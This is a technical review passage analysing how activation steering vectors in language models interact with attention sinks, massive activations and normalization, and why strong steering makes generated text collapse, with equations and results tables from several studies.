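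Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured attention while a steering vector was active. They added a vector $w$ to the queries of every head in every layer, computed in each head as the average query on examples of a behaviour minus the average on contrasting examples:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i+\lambda w,\qquad \delta_{ij}=\frac{\lambda\,w\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

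Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength and $\delta_{ij}$ is the resulting change in the logit from token $i$ to token $j$. Since the softmax ignores a change that is the same for all tokens, only the differences matter:

$$\delta_{ij}-\delta_{im}=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\;w\cdot(k_j-k_m)$$

If $j$ is the sink and $m$ is an ordinary token, this difference plays the same role as $\sin\varphi\;g_v$ in the residual-stream formula. But query steering acts after RMSNorm, so it leaves the original gap at full size. Its effect on the logits also has no upper limit, so a large enough $\lambda$ will put nearly all the attention on whichever key matches $w$ best. Under residual-stream steering, the gap instead levels off at the vector's own value.

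Luo and colleagues then tested whether steering draws attention away from the tokens that a head normally uses. For each head at each generation step, they defined the focus set as the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of the head's attention without steering. In texts of about 250 tokens, these sets contained fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers steered toward power-seeking at $\lambda$ = 4 and compared each focus set's share of attention before and after steering. The table shows how often that share fell by a given amount, counting each head at each generation step as one case.

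| Fall in the focus set's share of attention | Ordinary tasks | Power-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 percentage points | 31% | 29% |
| At least 15 percentage points | 22% | 20% |
| At least 25 percentage points | 10% | 8% |

The ordinary tasks included mathematics problems, instructions, commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Large drops became more common as $\lambda$ increased, and a minority of heads accounted for much of the change. When Luo and colleagues steered only the 20% of heads they identified as most at risk in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the focus set lost at least 10 points in 48% of cases.

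The steered model also made mistakes that suggest it no longer attended to particular words and numbers in the prompt. At $\lambda$ = 5, its accuracy on 100 school-level mathematics problems fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of its answers included a false claim that the problem left out necessary information. One answer listed the price of a pizza as missing, although the problem gave it as $15. These errors are quite different from the repetitive gibberish of a full collapse.

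Steering did more harm in longer texts, as the equations predict when many tokens compete for attention. In a test that hides a fact in a text, a query-steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct retrieved the fact 99.5% of the time at 1,000 tokens but 72.6% at 16,000. Without steering, the rate at 16,000 tokens was 97.8%.

### Do the focus sets contain the sink?

In any head with a strong sink, the focus tokens include the sink. Luo and colleagues describe focus tokens as the ones a model relies on for reasoning and retrieval, but they define them by attention alone and don't exclude the first token. The tokens outside a focus set receive at most 20% of the attention in total, so any token that receives more than 20% must be in the set. A sink that receives 80% or more is the entire focus set.

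This second case is probably common, since 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B put that much attention on the first token. That figure comes from the base model and different texts, so the percentage in these experiments may differ. But in any such head, a fall in the focus set's share of attention is a fall in the sink's share.

The published figures therefore combine attention lost by the sink with attention lost by informative words. They can also miss attention that moves from the sink to another token in the same focus set, because the set's total stays the same. The results are good evidence that a steering vector can spread attention over tokens that a head normally ignores, but they don't show how much of that attention came from the sink. Reporting the first token's share separately would show that.

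### Why steering the residual stream is harder to analyse

Luo and colleagues chose query steering partly because it changes the logits through a single term. Adding a vector to the residual stream instead changes the queries, keys, values and MLP input. They also worked out an intermediate case, adding the vector to the input of the attention block after normalization. This changes both queries and keys, which adds three terms to each logit. Two are the same for all tokens and cancel, leaving only the term from query steering (again ignoring the rotation of queries and keys).

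This simplification fails when the vector is added before RMSNorm. Each token then has its own $r$, so after normalization different tokens contain different amounts of the steering vector, and the sink contains almost none. The two terms no longer cancel, and the original logits also shrink by different factors.

Steering also adds part of the steering vector to each steered token's value vector, so a head's output would change even if every attention weight stayed the same. Query steering doesn't change the values, so it can only work by moving attention. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that residual-stream steering of refusals acts mainly through values and MLPs, with little contribution from queries and keys. The attention losses in *Don't Lose Focus* may therefore be larger than those from a residual-stream vector with an equally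 strong effect on behaviour.

The formulas for the residual stream are exact only for the first attention block after the vector is added. Later blocks also receive outputs that earlier blocks computed from steered inputs, and the changes in those outputs could offset or reinforce the vector.

The simple formula would be fairly easy to test. One unsteered run gives every head's queries and keys, and multiplying the steering vector by each query matrix gives $q_v$. These values are enough to calculate $g$ and $g_v$ for each head at the layer where the vector enters, and to predict the sink's share of attention at any steering strength. A second run with the vector added to a single token would test the prediction. Repeating the test with all ordinary tokens steered would show how much the changes in their keys further alter the sink's share.

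## Can an added vector turn an ordinary token into a sink?

If an ordinary token's hidden state points nearly the same way as the first token's, RMSNorm gives the two tokens almost the same key, and both attract attention. Researchers have created new sinks by editing a single token, and extra sinks form naturally on image tokens and repeated words. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a typical steering vector can create a sink, but the equations show how large the vector's component along the sink's direction would have to be.

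### How much of the sink's direction is enough

Let $c$ be the length of that component divided by the norm of the token that receives it. Ordinary hidden states are nearly at right angles to the sink's. If the vector points exactly in the sink's direction, a later, unsteered token therefore gives the steered token $j$ the logit

$$\ell_j' = \frac{\ell_j + c\,\ell_{\text{sink}}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

which approaches the sink's own logit as $c$ grows. The table applies this to a head with 100 ordinary tokens at a logit of 0 and a sink at 8. The last column assumes that the vector also changes the queries but adds nothing to their match with any key.

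| $c$ | Attention on one steered token | Attention left on the original sink with all 100 tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 34% |
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 1% |

A single steered token starts to compete with the original sink for attention somewhere between $c$ = 1 and $c$ = 3. It also passes on less of its own content, because its value vector moves toward the sink's, which is near zero. At $c$ = 3, about a third of the original value remains.

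Steering every token this way instead makes all the keys resemble the sink's, so the sink no longer stands out and attention spreads almost evenly. At $c$ = 1 the sink receives 5% of the attention, compared with 74% for a neutral vector of the same length. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the sink's direction probably does affect the queries. The first token can attend only to itself, so training puts little pressure on the query that its direction produces.

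Imitating a sink takes a much shorter vector than cancelling one. In LLaMA2-7B, where an ordinary token has a norm of roughly 20, $c$ = 3 requires values of about 52 and 31 on the two massive coordinates, compared with 2,622 and 1,547 for the real sink. The smaller values wouldn't count as massive activations, since the usual definition requires a magnitude above 100.

Most steering vectors would point only partly in the sink's direction. If a vector is as long as the hidden state and has a cosine of 0.2 with that direction, it raises the token's logit by 1.1, which roughly triples the attention on that token. A cosine of -0.2 lowers the logit by the same amount.

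Before the emergence layer, an even smaller component might be enough, but it would have to point in the trigger direction of the MLP that writes the massive activation. By the quadratic formula for LLaMA2-7B, a component with $c$ = 0.2 along the trigger direction would produce about 4% of the usual massive activation, which is still nearly six times an ordinary token's norm. The real threshold is probably higher because of the MLP's gating function. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, the relevant gate inputs are positive for sink tokens and negative for others. A small component might leave an ordinary token's gate inputs negative, and the gate would then block most of the signal.

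### Experiments that created sinks

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports the experiment closest to steering, which created new sinks at position 10 in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One method was to stop the token at that position from attending to earlier tokens, so that it could attend only to itself, as a first token does.

The researchers also created a sink by changing the token's attention output $o$. They computed the average output $\mu$ over many random tokens and moved $o$ away from it:

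$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o-\mu) = \lambda o - (\lambda-1)\,\mu$$

Increasing $\lambda$ steadily increased the attention on the token. As a control, the researchers multiplied $o$ by $\lambda$ without using the average, and no sink formed. The right-hand side of the equation shows that the two edits differ only by $(\lambda-1)\mu$, a vector that doesn't depend on the token. A sink therefore formed only when the researchers subtracted this fixed vector, which is good evidence that direction matters more than length. However, they subtracted it from an output they had also amplified, by a factor of 30 in the Llama-3-8B example, so subtracting it might have no effect by itself.

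The audio-visual speech study rotated hidden states directly. Its model, built on Llama 3.2 3B, had sinks at positions 0, 20 and 21, all with nearly parallel hidden states and the same massive coordinates. Rotating the two later sinks toward ordinary tokens had removed them. The researchers then did the reverse to an ordinary token at position 10, giving it the first token's direction but keeping its own norm:

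$$h_{10} \leftarrow \lVert h_{10}\rVert\,\frac{h_0}{\lVert h_0\rVert}$$

The token became a sink and developed massive activations. A vector with an ordinary norm is too small to contain a massive activation, so a later MLP must have added it. The rotation therefore probably came before the emergence layer's MLP, and the model's own circuit then produced the massive activations and the sink. The paper shows this only for individual examples and doesn't report averages over many inputs. The experiment also replaced the token's direction completely, so it doesn't show how small a rotation would be enough.

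Cancedda swapped "dark" components between texts, which did no special harm. This is a weak test of imitation, because the swap left the first token unchanged and the other components came from ordinary tokens, which normally lack the first token's massive activation. Adding the first token's dark component to an ordinary token would be a much better test.

A vector might also imitate a sink without using the massive coordinates, because a token attracts attention only through its key. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink keys weakened the sinks and lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on a video question test from 65.8% to 61.3%. A head compresses thousands of residual-stream coordinates into a key of about 128 numbers, so many different vectors can produce the same key. But the massive coordinates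 produce sinks in many heads at once, while another vector may imitate the sink in one head and not in others, because each group of heads has its own key matrix.

Resembling the sink's value vector is not enough to turn an ordinary token into a sink. When researchers in the same study rotated the head outputs of ordinary tokens toward that vector, attention to the sinks fell, and accuracy on three tests rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

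### Image tokens with massive activations

LLaVA-1.5-7B answers questions about images by feeding image tokens into a language model from the LLaMA2 family. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some image tokens attract a lot of attention whatever the question. Most of these tokens show background. These high-attention tokens have massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, as the first token does.

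Kang and colleagues classified a token as a sink if one of these coordinates was at least 20 times the root mean square of the hidden state. With 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate at this threshold has a magnitude equal to 31% of the token's norm, which corresponds to $c$ ≈ 0.33. Among image tokens with high attention, the threshold separated irrelevant tokens from relevant ones well, but some tokens above it received little attention.

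The threshold works badly in Qwen2.5-Omni, where it labelled most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks, including image tokens that showed the object in the question. The massive coordinates in that model are also outlier features, meaning they have fairly large values on many ordinary tokens, so a token can have a third of its norm in one massive coordinate without being a sink. The formula gives a similar result. At $c$ = 0.33, a token in the example head would receive 12 times as much attention as an ordinary one, but only 0.4% of the total.

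These extra sinks seem to do little harm in LLaVA. When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them, performance hardly changed, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. LLaVA formed these sinks during training and could adapt to them, but a model has had no such chance to adapt to a sink created by steering.

### Repeated words

Repeating a word many times can also activate the first-token circuit. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* explains that when a fixed prefix comes before $n$ copies of one word, the prefix's share of attention shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Attention at the last copy then averages almost entirely over copies of the same word, so the last copy's hidden state approaches that of the word alone at the start of a text.

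| Model | Approximate repeats needed to create a sink |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

In LLaMA-2 7B, the MLP unit mainly responsible is number 7890 in the second layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* identifies the same unit and shows that it writes mostly to a few coordinates, including 2533. When Yona and colleagues switched off the units they had identified, the norms of the first token and the repeated words fell sharply. But some words, such as "another", "bit" and "dust", didn't create sinks in LLaMA-2 even after many repeats.

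Models with these extra sinks often stop repeating the word and write unrelated text. In published examples, the models could keep repeating the word once researchers held the responsible unit at a normal value for every token after the first. This is fairly direct evidence that extra sinks can disrupt a model's output.

If a strongly steered model starts to repeat itself, the repetition could in principle create more sinks and degrade the output further. But this would take hundreds or thousands of repeats, and steered text often becomes repetitive within a few dozen tokens, so these false sinks can't explain how the repetition begins.

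### Attention without imitation

Some tokens attract extra attention without resembling the first token. Cancedda looked for tokens in LLaMA2-13B that received a steady, fairly large amount of attention from later tokens. From about layer 13, these tokens had unusually large dark components, but their cosine similarity with the first token was close to zero, about the same as for other tokens.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a similar result for boundary tokens, which received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content words even though their median magnitude in the massive coordinates was about the same (0.71 versus 0.73). If a token receives extra attention in a steering experiment, researchers would therefore need to check its hidden state or key before concluding that it imitates the sink.

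### What several sinks do to a model

When a model processes a long text in separate pieces, each piece produces its own sink, because the piece's first token can attend only to itself. This method, called parallel context encoding, saves computation. Only the final part of the text, such as a question, can attend to all the pieces.

In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training. These are their results for texts of about 8,000 tokens.

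| Pieces | Perplexity | Learning from examples in the prompt | Answering from documents | Finding planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.35 | 66.0% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 5.66 | 63.6% | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 6.16 | 57.2% | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| 16 | 7.97 | 34.0% | 41.8% | 2.2% |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.8% | 33.0% | 0.0% |

A second sink did little damage, but with 16 sinks the model almost completely lost its ability to find a planted fact. Attention entropy, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$, which is higher when a token spreads its attention more widely, rose with the number of sinks. On the language modelling test, entropy and performance were closely related, with a correlation of about 0.95.

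The pieces also can't exchange information, which could cause much of the damage by itself. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues put one shared prefix before all the pieces to give them a common sink. This lowered the entropy and recovered part of the lost performance, especially with many pieces. The content of the prefix hardly mattered, and even line breaks helped. The pieces still couldn't attend to one another, so the improvement suggests that competing sinks caused some of the harm.

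New sinks could interfere with retrieval by drawing attention away from the relevant token. Suppose a head gives that token a logit of 10, an existing sink a logit of 8 and 99 other tokens a logit of 0. The relevant token then receives 88% of the attention. If 15 of the other tokens become sinks with a logit of 8, its share falls to 32%.

An idle head with 16 equal sinks, by contrast, could still put nearly all its attention on tokens with near-zero value vectors, so its output would stay small even though its entropy had risen by about 2.8 nats. High entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost its sinks. After strong steering, one would have to check whether the attention went to imitation sinks or to tokens with normal value vectors.

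The audio-visual speech model gives some evidence that extra sinks can do harm even when they form during training. The researchers fine-tuned it with a penalty on the similarity between the first token and all others, which removed the later sinks. With the video compressed fivefold, the penalty lowered the word error rate for lip-reading from 45.2% to 34.1%. Without compression, the rate barely changed, from 25.8% to 25.6%. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by its performance, and the penalty may have helped in other ways, so the gain is only a rough guide to how much harm the sinks did.

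### How a steering vector could pick up the sink's direction

A mean-difference vector averaged over all tokens can inherit massive values when the two sets of texts differ in length. The number of sink tokens in each set matters too. Let $L_+$ and $L_-$ be the lengths of the target and contrasting texts, and let $k_+$ and $k_-$ be the number of sink tokens in each. The difference then contains approximately

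$$\left(\frac{k_+}{L_+}-\frac{k_-}{L_-}\right) h_{\text{sink}}$$

This contamination points exactly in the sink's direction, so its massive coordinates have the same ratio as the sink's. In LLaMA2-7B, where the sink has a norm of about 3,040, a modest difference in text length causes enough contamination to matter.

| Target texts | Contrasting texts | Sink component at $\alpha$ = 1 | $c$ on an ordinary token |
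|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, 1 sink | 54 tokens, 1 sink | 20 | 1.0 |
| 100 tokens, 2 sinks | 100 tokens, 1 sink | 30 | 1.5 |
| 500 tokens, 1 sink | 1,000 tokens, 1 sink | 3 | 0.15 |

The case in the second row could arise if only the target texts contain a period or newline, since the first such delimiter also becomes a sink in LLaMA2-7B. If the target texts are longer or have fewer sinks than the contrasting ones, the vector's component along the sink's direction has the opposite sign and pushes tokens away from that direction. Using a negative $\alpha$ to suppress a behaviour reverses the sign again. Rescaling the vector to length 1 doesn't remove the problem, because the sink's direction still makes up the same fraction of it.

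Contrastive activation addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists among the most common methods, largely avoids this by using only the last token of each text. But the last token may itself be a sink. Suppose one of 100 pairs has a target text that ends with its first period and a contrasting text that ends with an ordinary word. If the period's massive activation is as large as the first token's, this pair alone adds about 30 to the average, or 1.5 times an ordinary token's norm.

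A few unusual pairs can dominate a steering vector. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, the differences for some pairs were about ten times larger than the rest. Rescaling every difference to length 1 before averaging improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts and made none worse by more than one point. The paper doesn't connect these large differences to sinks, and the differences varied less in size in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B.

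*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses activations from all tokens but should be fairly safe, because it pairs each target activation with the most similar contrasting one before subtracting. The activations of sink tokens point in nearly the same direction, so the method should pair them with each other whenever both sets in a batch contain one. The subtraction then cancels most of the massive activation.

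A steering vector made from a single average, with nothing subtracted, is more likely to turn an ordinary token into a sink. Tuomi notes that in some models with strong massive activations, the average hidden state has its largest values in the coordinates where those activations occur. In Phi-2, however, the average direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.17 with the first token's direction in the middle layers.

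There appear to be no published measurements of how much of a mean-difference vector lies along the sink's direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) shows that results depend strongly on which hidden states the vector is built from, but those states differ in many ways besides their sink component, and any of these could explain the result. The nearest measurement comes from Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), who computed refusal vectors at the last token before the model's answer in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. In all four models, it took 51% to 54% of the coordinates to account for 95% of the vector's squared norm. There are only a handful of massive coordinates, so they can't have made up almost all of these vectors. They could still hold a smaller share, which the paper doesn't report.

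Anyone with a steering vector could measure this with one unsteered run. Let $\hat s$ be the first token's hidden state at the steering layer, rescaled to length 1, and let $h$ be an ordinary token's hidden state there. Then

$$c = \frac{\alpha\, v\cdot \hat s}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the magnitude of $c$ would typically be about $r/64$. A much larger magnitude after the emergence layer would suggest contamination. If $c$ is near $+0.5$, steering every token would be enough to weaken the sink considerably.

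## How much of the breakdown under strong steering comes from attention?

A strong steering vector can weaken attention sinks, but it also reaches the MLPs and the final vocabulary scores without passing through attention. When the vector is added near the end of a model, these other effects are probably enough to make the text break down. When it is added earlier, as it usually is, attention may still cause much of the damage. At ordinary strength, changes in attention weights contribute little to the intended effect of steering, but there seems to be no published test of their role at strengths where the text breaks down.

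### Freezing attention at ordinary strength

The most direct way to measure the role of attention is to steer a model while holding its attention weights fixed. Cheng and colleagues did this with mean-difference vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. For each new token, they ran the model without steering on the text so far and saved the attention weights of every head. They then ran it again on the same text, adding the vector to every token and using the saved weights at every layer, and took the most likely next token. The sinks therefore received the same attention as they would have without steering.

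Freezing the attention weights reduced the vector's effect on refusals by only 8.83% on average, and by 3% to 15% in individual tests. Freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%, and removing the steering vector from the MLP inputs reduced it by 45%. (These routes interact, so the losses don't add up to 100%.)

This result is weak evidence about collapse. The vectors were strong enough to change whether a model refused, but they were not meant to break the model. Cheng and colleagues also measured refusals, and a change in attention could damage the text while contributing almost nothing to the change in refusals.

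Stronger steering could also make attention weights matter more, because the value route depends on them. The steering vector adds the same component to every steered token's value vector. A head passes this component on in proportion to the attention it gives to steered tokens, and a sink with an intact massive activation contributes almost none of it. In the earlier worked example, where a sink has a logit 8 higher than 100 ordinary tokens, a neutral vector at $r$ = 1 makes the head pass on about eight times as much of any component that the ordinary tokens' value vectors share. A weakened sink could therefore amplify damage that appears to come from the values.

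Vectors trained to improve reasoning also seem to work mostly without changing attention. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find vectors that made Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct better at mathematics. When they added a vector after the attention step of each model's last block, instead of just before the block, it kept more than half of its benefit in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

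In Qwen, adding the vector to the input of any single query or key projection had little effect, but adding it to the input of one particular value projection restored the full benefit. In Llama, no single head accounted for the remaining benefit, so several heads may contribute together. The experiment is limited as evidence about collapse because attention could change in only one block. Training also selects for vectors that improve the answers, so it would be unlikely to produce one that badly disrupted attention.

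### Collapse in a model without attention

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model that has no attention at all. It stores one hidden vector $h$ for each text and computes the score of each vocabulary token $z$ as $w_z \cdot h$, where $w_z$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Steering then changes the next-token probabilities to

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha s_z}, \qquad s_z = w_z \cdot v$$

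As $\alpha$ grows, the token with the largest $s_z$ eventually takes nearly all the probability. Most other tokens related to the target concept first become more likely and then less likely. For small $\alpha$, if the model has learned its training data perfectly, the average prediction loss rises by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s_z)\big]$$

The variance is over the next tokens the unsteered model would predict, and the average is over texts. A vector therefore does more harm if it gives very different scores to tokens that are all plausible in the same position.

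Taimeskhanov and colleagues found similar patterns in eleven real language models. With a vector for joy at $\alpha$ = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A model that gives high probability to the same few words regardless of context will tend to repeat itself. In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, which also led to degenerate text. The unembedding alone can cause repetition, so repetition is poor evidence of a broken attention sink.

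These experiments can't show how much attention contributes, because the real models had working attention blocks. In a real model, the vector before the final normalization is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the steering layer and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that later blocks add. Each block receives a normalized input, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. But many models collapse long before $\alpha v$ dominates. The Eiffel Tower vector that produced gibberish in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had $r$ ≈ 0.7 at layer 15. The residual stream grows with depth, so the same vector has $r$ of only about 0.37 at layer 30. The final normalization would then leave everything else at about 94% of its usual size. The vector still pushes the scores toward its own favourite tokens, but much of the damage probably comes from the way the blocks in between respond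 to it.

Those blocks include MLPs, which are also sensitive to dilution. An MLP unit multiplies two projections of the normalized hidden state. If the steering vector is at right angles to both the hidden state and the directions the unit reads, each projection is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. If the gating function is roughly linear in that range, their product is multiplied by $1/(1+r^2)$. A feature's effect would then fall to 67% at $r$ = 0.7, 50% at $r$ = 1 and 31% at $r$ = 1.5. A vector that isn't at right angles to those directions can also activate normally inactive units. A steered model could therefore lose much of its usual MLP output even if every head kept its normal attention weights.

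### How much steering different models tolerate

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) measured when eight models collapse under vectors not chosen for their meaning. Liu picked random MLP neurons, 24 per model in the main test, and added increasing multiples of the vector each neuron normally writes to the residual stream. The main sign of collapse was a sharp fall in the share of distinct word pairs in the generated text. The second column below gives the average relative strength at collapse.

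| Model | $r$ at collapse | Participation ratio | $r$ without the largest coordinate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 184 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Seven models collapsed when the added vector was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the hidden state, which corresponds to a turn of 54° to 61°. Gemma 3 collapsed after a turn of only 17°. Liu attributes this to how concentrated its hidden states are, as measured by the participation ratio. The usual formula for a vector is

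$$\mathrm{PR}(h) = \frac{\left(\sum_k h_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k h_k^4}$$

which equals 1 if a single coordinate holds the entire norm and $d$ if all coordinates have the same size. Across the eight models, collapse strength and participation ratio had a rank correlation of 0.67, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Phi-3.5 has the second lowest ratio but tolerates about as much steering as Llama.

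Gemma alone stands out because its norm is concentrated in one coordinate. Its participation ratio of 1.1 means that this coordinate holds about 95% of the squared norm, so the others together are only 22% as long as the whole vector. A steering vector with $r$ = 0.31 is therefore about 1.4 times as long as everything outside the largest coordinate. The last column of the table makes the same adjustment for every model, assuming that a single coordinate causes the concentration. The adjusted values lie between 1.4 and 2.0, whereas the original ones differ almost sixfold. Gemma's adjusted value is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.0, because its participation ratio is rounded to 1.1.

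This fits the idea that a model's useful information lies mostly outside the largest coordinate. In Gemma, normalization shrinks that information, so later blocks need large weights to read it, and those weights also magnify a steering vector. An outsized coordinate on ordinary tokens could therefore make a model fragile even if its attention sinks don't change. A similar coordinate on the sink token has the opposite effect, because it carries the information that later heads read from that token.

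It is unclear whether Gemma's largest coordinate is one of its massive coordinates. Liu measured norms at positions where the model generates text, and ordinary tokens usually lack massive activations. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 coordinates, so a participation ratio of 1.1 implies a value about 230 times the typical size of the others, which is below the usual criterion of 1,000 times the median. The coordinate could be an outlier feature that is large on most tokens. Liu describes Phi-3.5 as having massive activations too, so massive activations alone don't make a model fragile.

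Gemma's low threshold is also evidence against the simplest attention explanation, in which normalization shrinks the sink's logit advantage. In the same worked example, a neutral vector at Llama's collapse strength of 1.46 would leave the sink with 48% of the attention. At Gemma's collapse strength of 0.31, the sink would keep 95%, so shrinkage could not explain Gemma's collapse. Gemma's large weights might still let a vector push queries away from the sink, but testing this would require measurements.

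Liu found a weak trend for $r$ at collapse to fall slightly as the steering vector was added deeper in the model. If strong steering did most of its damage through attention, vectors added near the end should instead need to be stronger, because few attention blocks remain. The trend suggests that late vectors can break a model mainly through the last MLPs and the unembedding.

But the unembedding can't easily explain collapse from vectors added at early layers. Norms varied about tenfold across the layers Liu tested. If a vector has $r$ = 1.5 at a layer where the norm is a tenth of its final size, its $r$ is only 0.15 at the end, too little to dominate the scores directly. The vector must do most of its damage in the blocks in between, through attention, MLPs or both.

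### Growing norms across layers

Another explanation is that steering makes the hidden states too large. In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) added three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base. At a strength of 0.3, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.97 to 80,186. At 0.5, on a prompt about a public relations crisis, the norm of the residual stream reached 3.4 times its usual value, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. Deng concludes that the added vectors accumulate from layer to layer and push the hidden states outside the range seen in training.

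A larger norm shouldn't harm a pre-norm model by itself, because every block rescales its input. But it indicates how much the vectors have diluted the original content. If everything they add is orthogonal to the normal hidden state, a norm of 3.4 times the usual value means $r$ ≈ 3.2, and RMSNorm then shrinks the original content to 29% of its normal size. This dilution affects queries, MLP inputs and vocabulary scores alike, so Deng's measurements are consistent with every account of the collapse, including one based on attention.

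Deng's further tests show that keeping the norm constant doesn't prevent collapse. The tests used 50 school-level mathematics problems and the instruction-tuned model.

| Steering with three vectors | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Plain addition | 4% |
| Turning each attention block's output, norm unchanged | 98% |
| The same, without keeping the three directions separate | 92% |
| Turning each layer's whole output, norm unchanged | 4% |

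Interference between the three vectors doesn't seem to cause the collapse either, since accuracy stayed at 92% when Deng stopped keeping them separate. Deng explains the last row by saying that changing a layer's whole output corrupts the factual knowledge its MLP contributes.

The total rotation may be a simpler explanation. Deng's settings rotate a vector by up to about 9° per layer. Rotating an attention block's output this far changes only a small part of the residual stream, but rotating the whole residual stream could add up to nearly 60° over the 12 layers, which is about the angle at which Liu's random vectors made Qwen3.5-4B collapse. The real total was probably smaller, because each layer also writes new content.

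Attention could still have contributed to this collapse, because a large norm does not protect a sink from rotation if the operation also includes the first position. Deng recorded norms and output probabilities but not attention weights.

### Equal distortion, different damage

A vector's direction matters as well as its size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) compared vectors that changed the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B by the same amount. One, subtracted at every token, combined three features associated with philosophical language, and the others were 50 random directions. Both kinds of vector raised the average norm about 1.5-fold and gave an average cosine of 0.64 between the original and changed hidden states, which corresponds to $r$ ≈ 1.2.

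Subtracting the three features replaced content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs, such as a soup recipe with the ingredient "Tomato Vc. 100+". The random directions did this in 6 of 2,400 outputs. In Gemma 2 2B, adding three features made 58.3% of outputs on unrelated tasks degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random vectors of the same length.

Random directions also did damage, though. In Qwen, they reduced the variety of words to 65% of its usual level, compared with 56% for the three features, so the two differed more in the kind of damage than in the amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three features, matched for length. None produced the meaningless codes in 360 outputs, but between 8% and 54% of their outputs degenerated in other ways, compared with 4% for the original set.

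The same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Liu's random neuron vectors caused collapse at an average $r$ of 1.46, about twice the strength at which the Eiffel Tower vector produced gibberish. The two tests used different prompts and criteria, so the ratio is only approximate.

Harmful directions could act through attention, because vectors of equal length and angle can match a head's keys very differently. At $r$ = 1.2, the example sink would keep 63% of the attention under a vector that matches all keys equally, but only 0.4% under a vector that by itself would give the sink a logit 8 lower than the other tokens. But directions also differ in which MLP units they activate and which words they make more likely, so the comparison isn't evidence for attention over the other routes.

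The averages may also hide changes at the sink. In Qwen, the mean norm was 1,577 over the prompt's tokens but only about 840 over generated tokens. A very large norm at the first token alone could produce that difference. Two vectors matched on average norm and angle may therefore affect the sink differently.

### Why huge coefficients can be harmless

LayerNorm explains how GPT-2 XL could still write mostly grammatical text with the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector added to a couple of tokens at 2,000 times its normal size. The added vector is so large that later blocks change the steered hidden states relatively little, and those states remain almost pure steering vector. But LayerNorm rescales them before attention computes their keys and values, so the keys and values have an ordinary size. The steered positions lose their own content, while the rest of the prompt and the first token stay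 intact.

Above a certain strength, making the steering vector larger has little further effect. The "Anger" vector is about as long as the hidden states it is added to, so a strength of 10 would already turn a perpendicular hidden state to within 6° of the vector's direction. Raising the strength from 10 to 2,000 could turn the state by at most another 6°.

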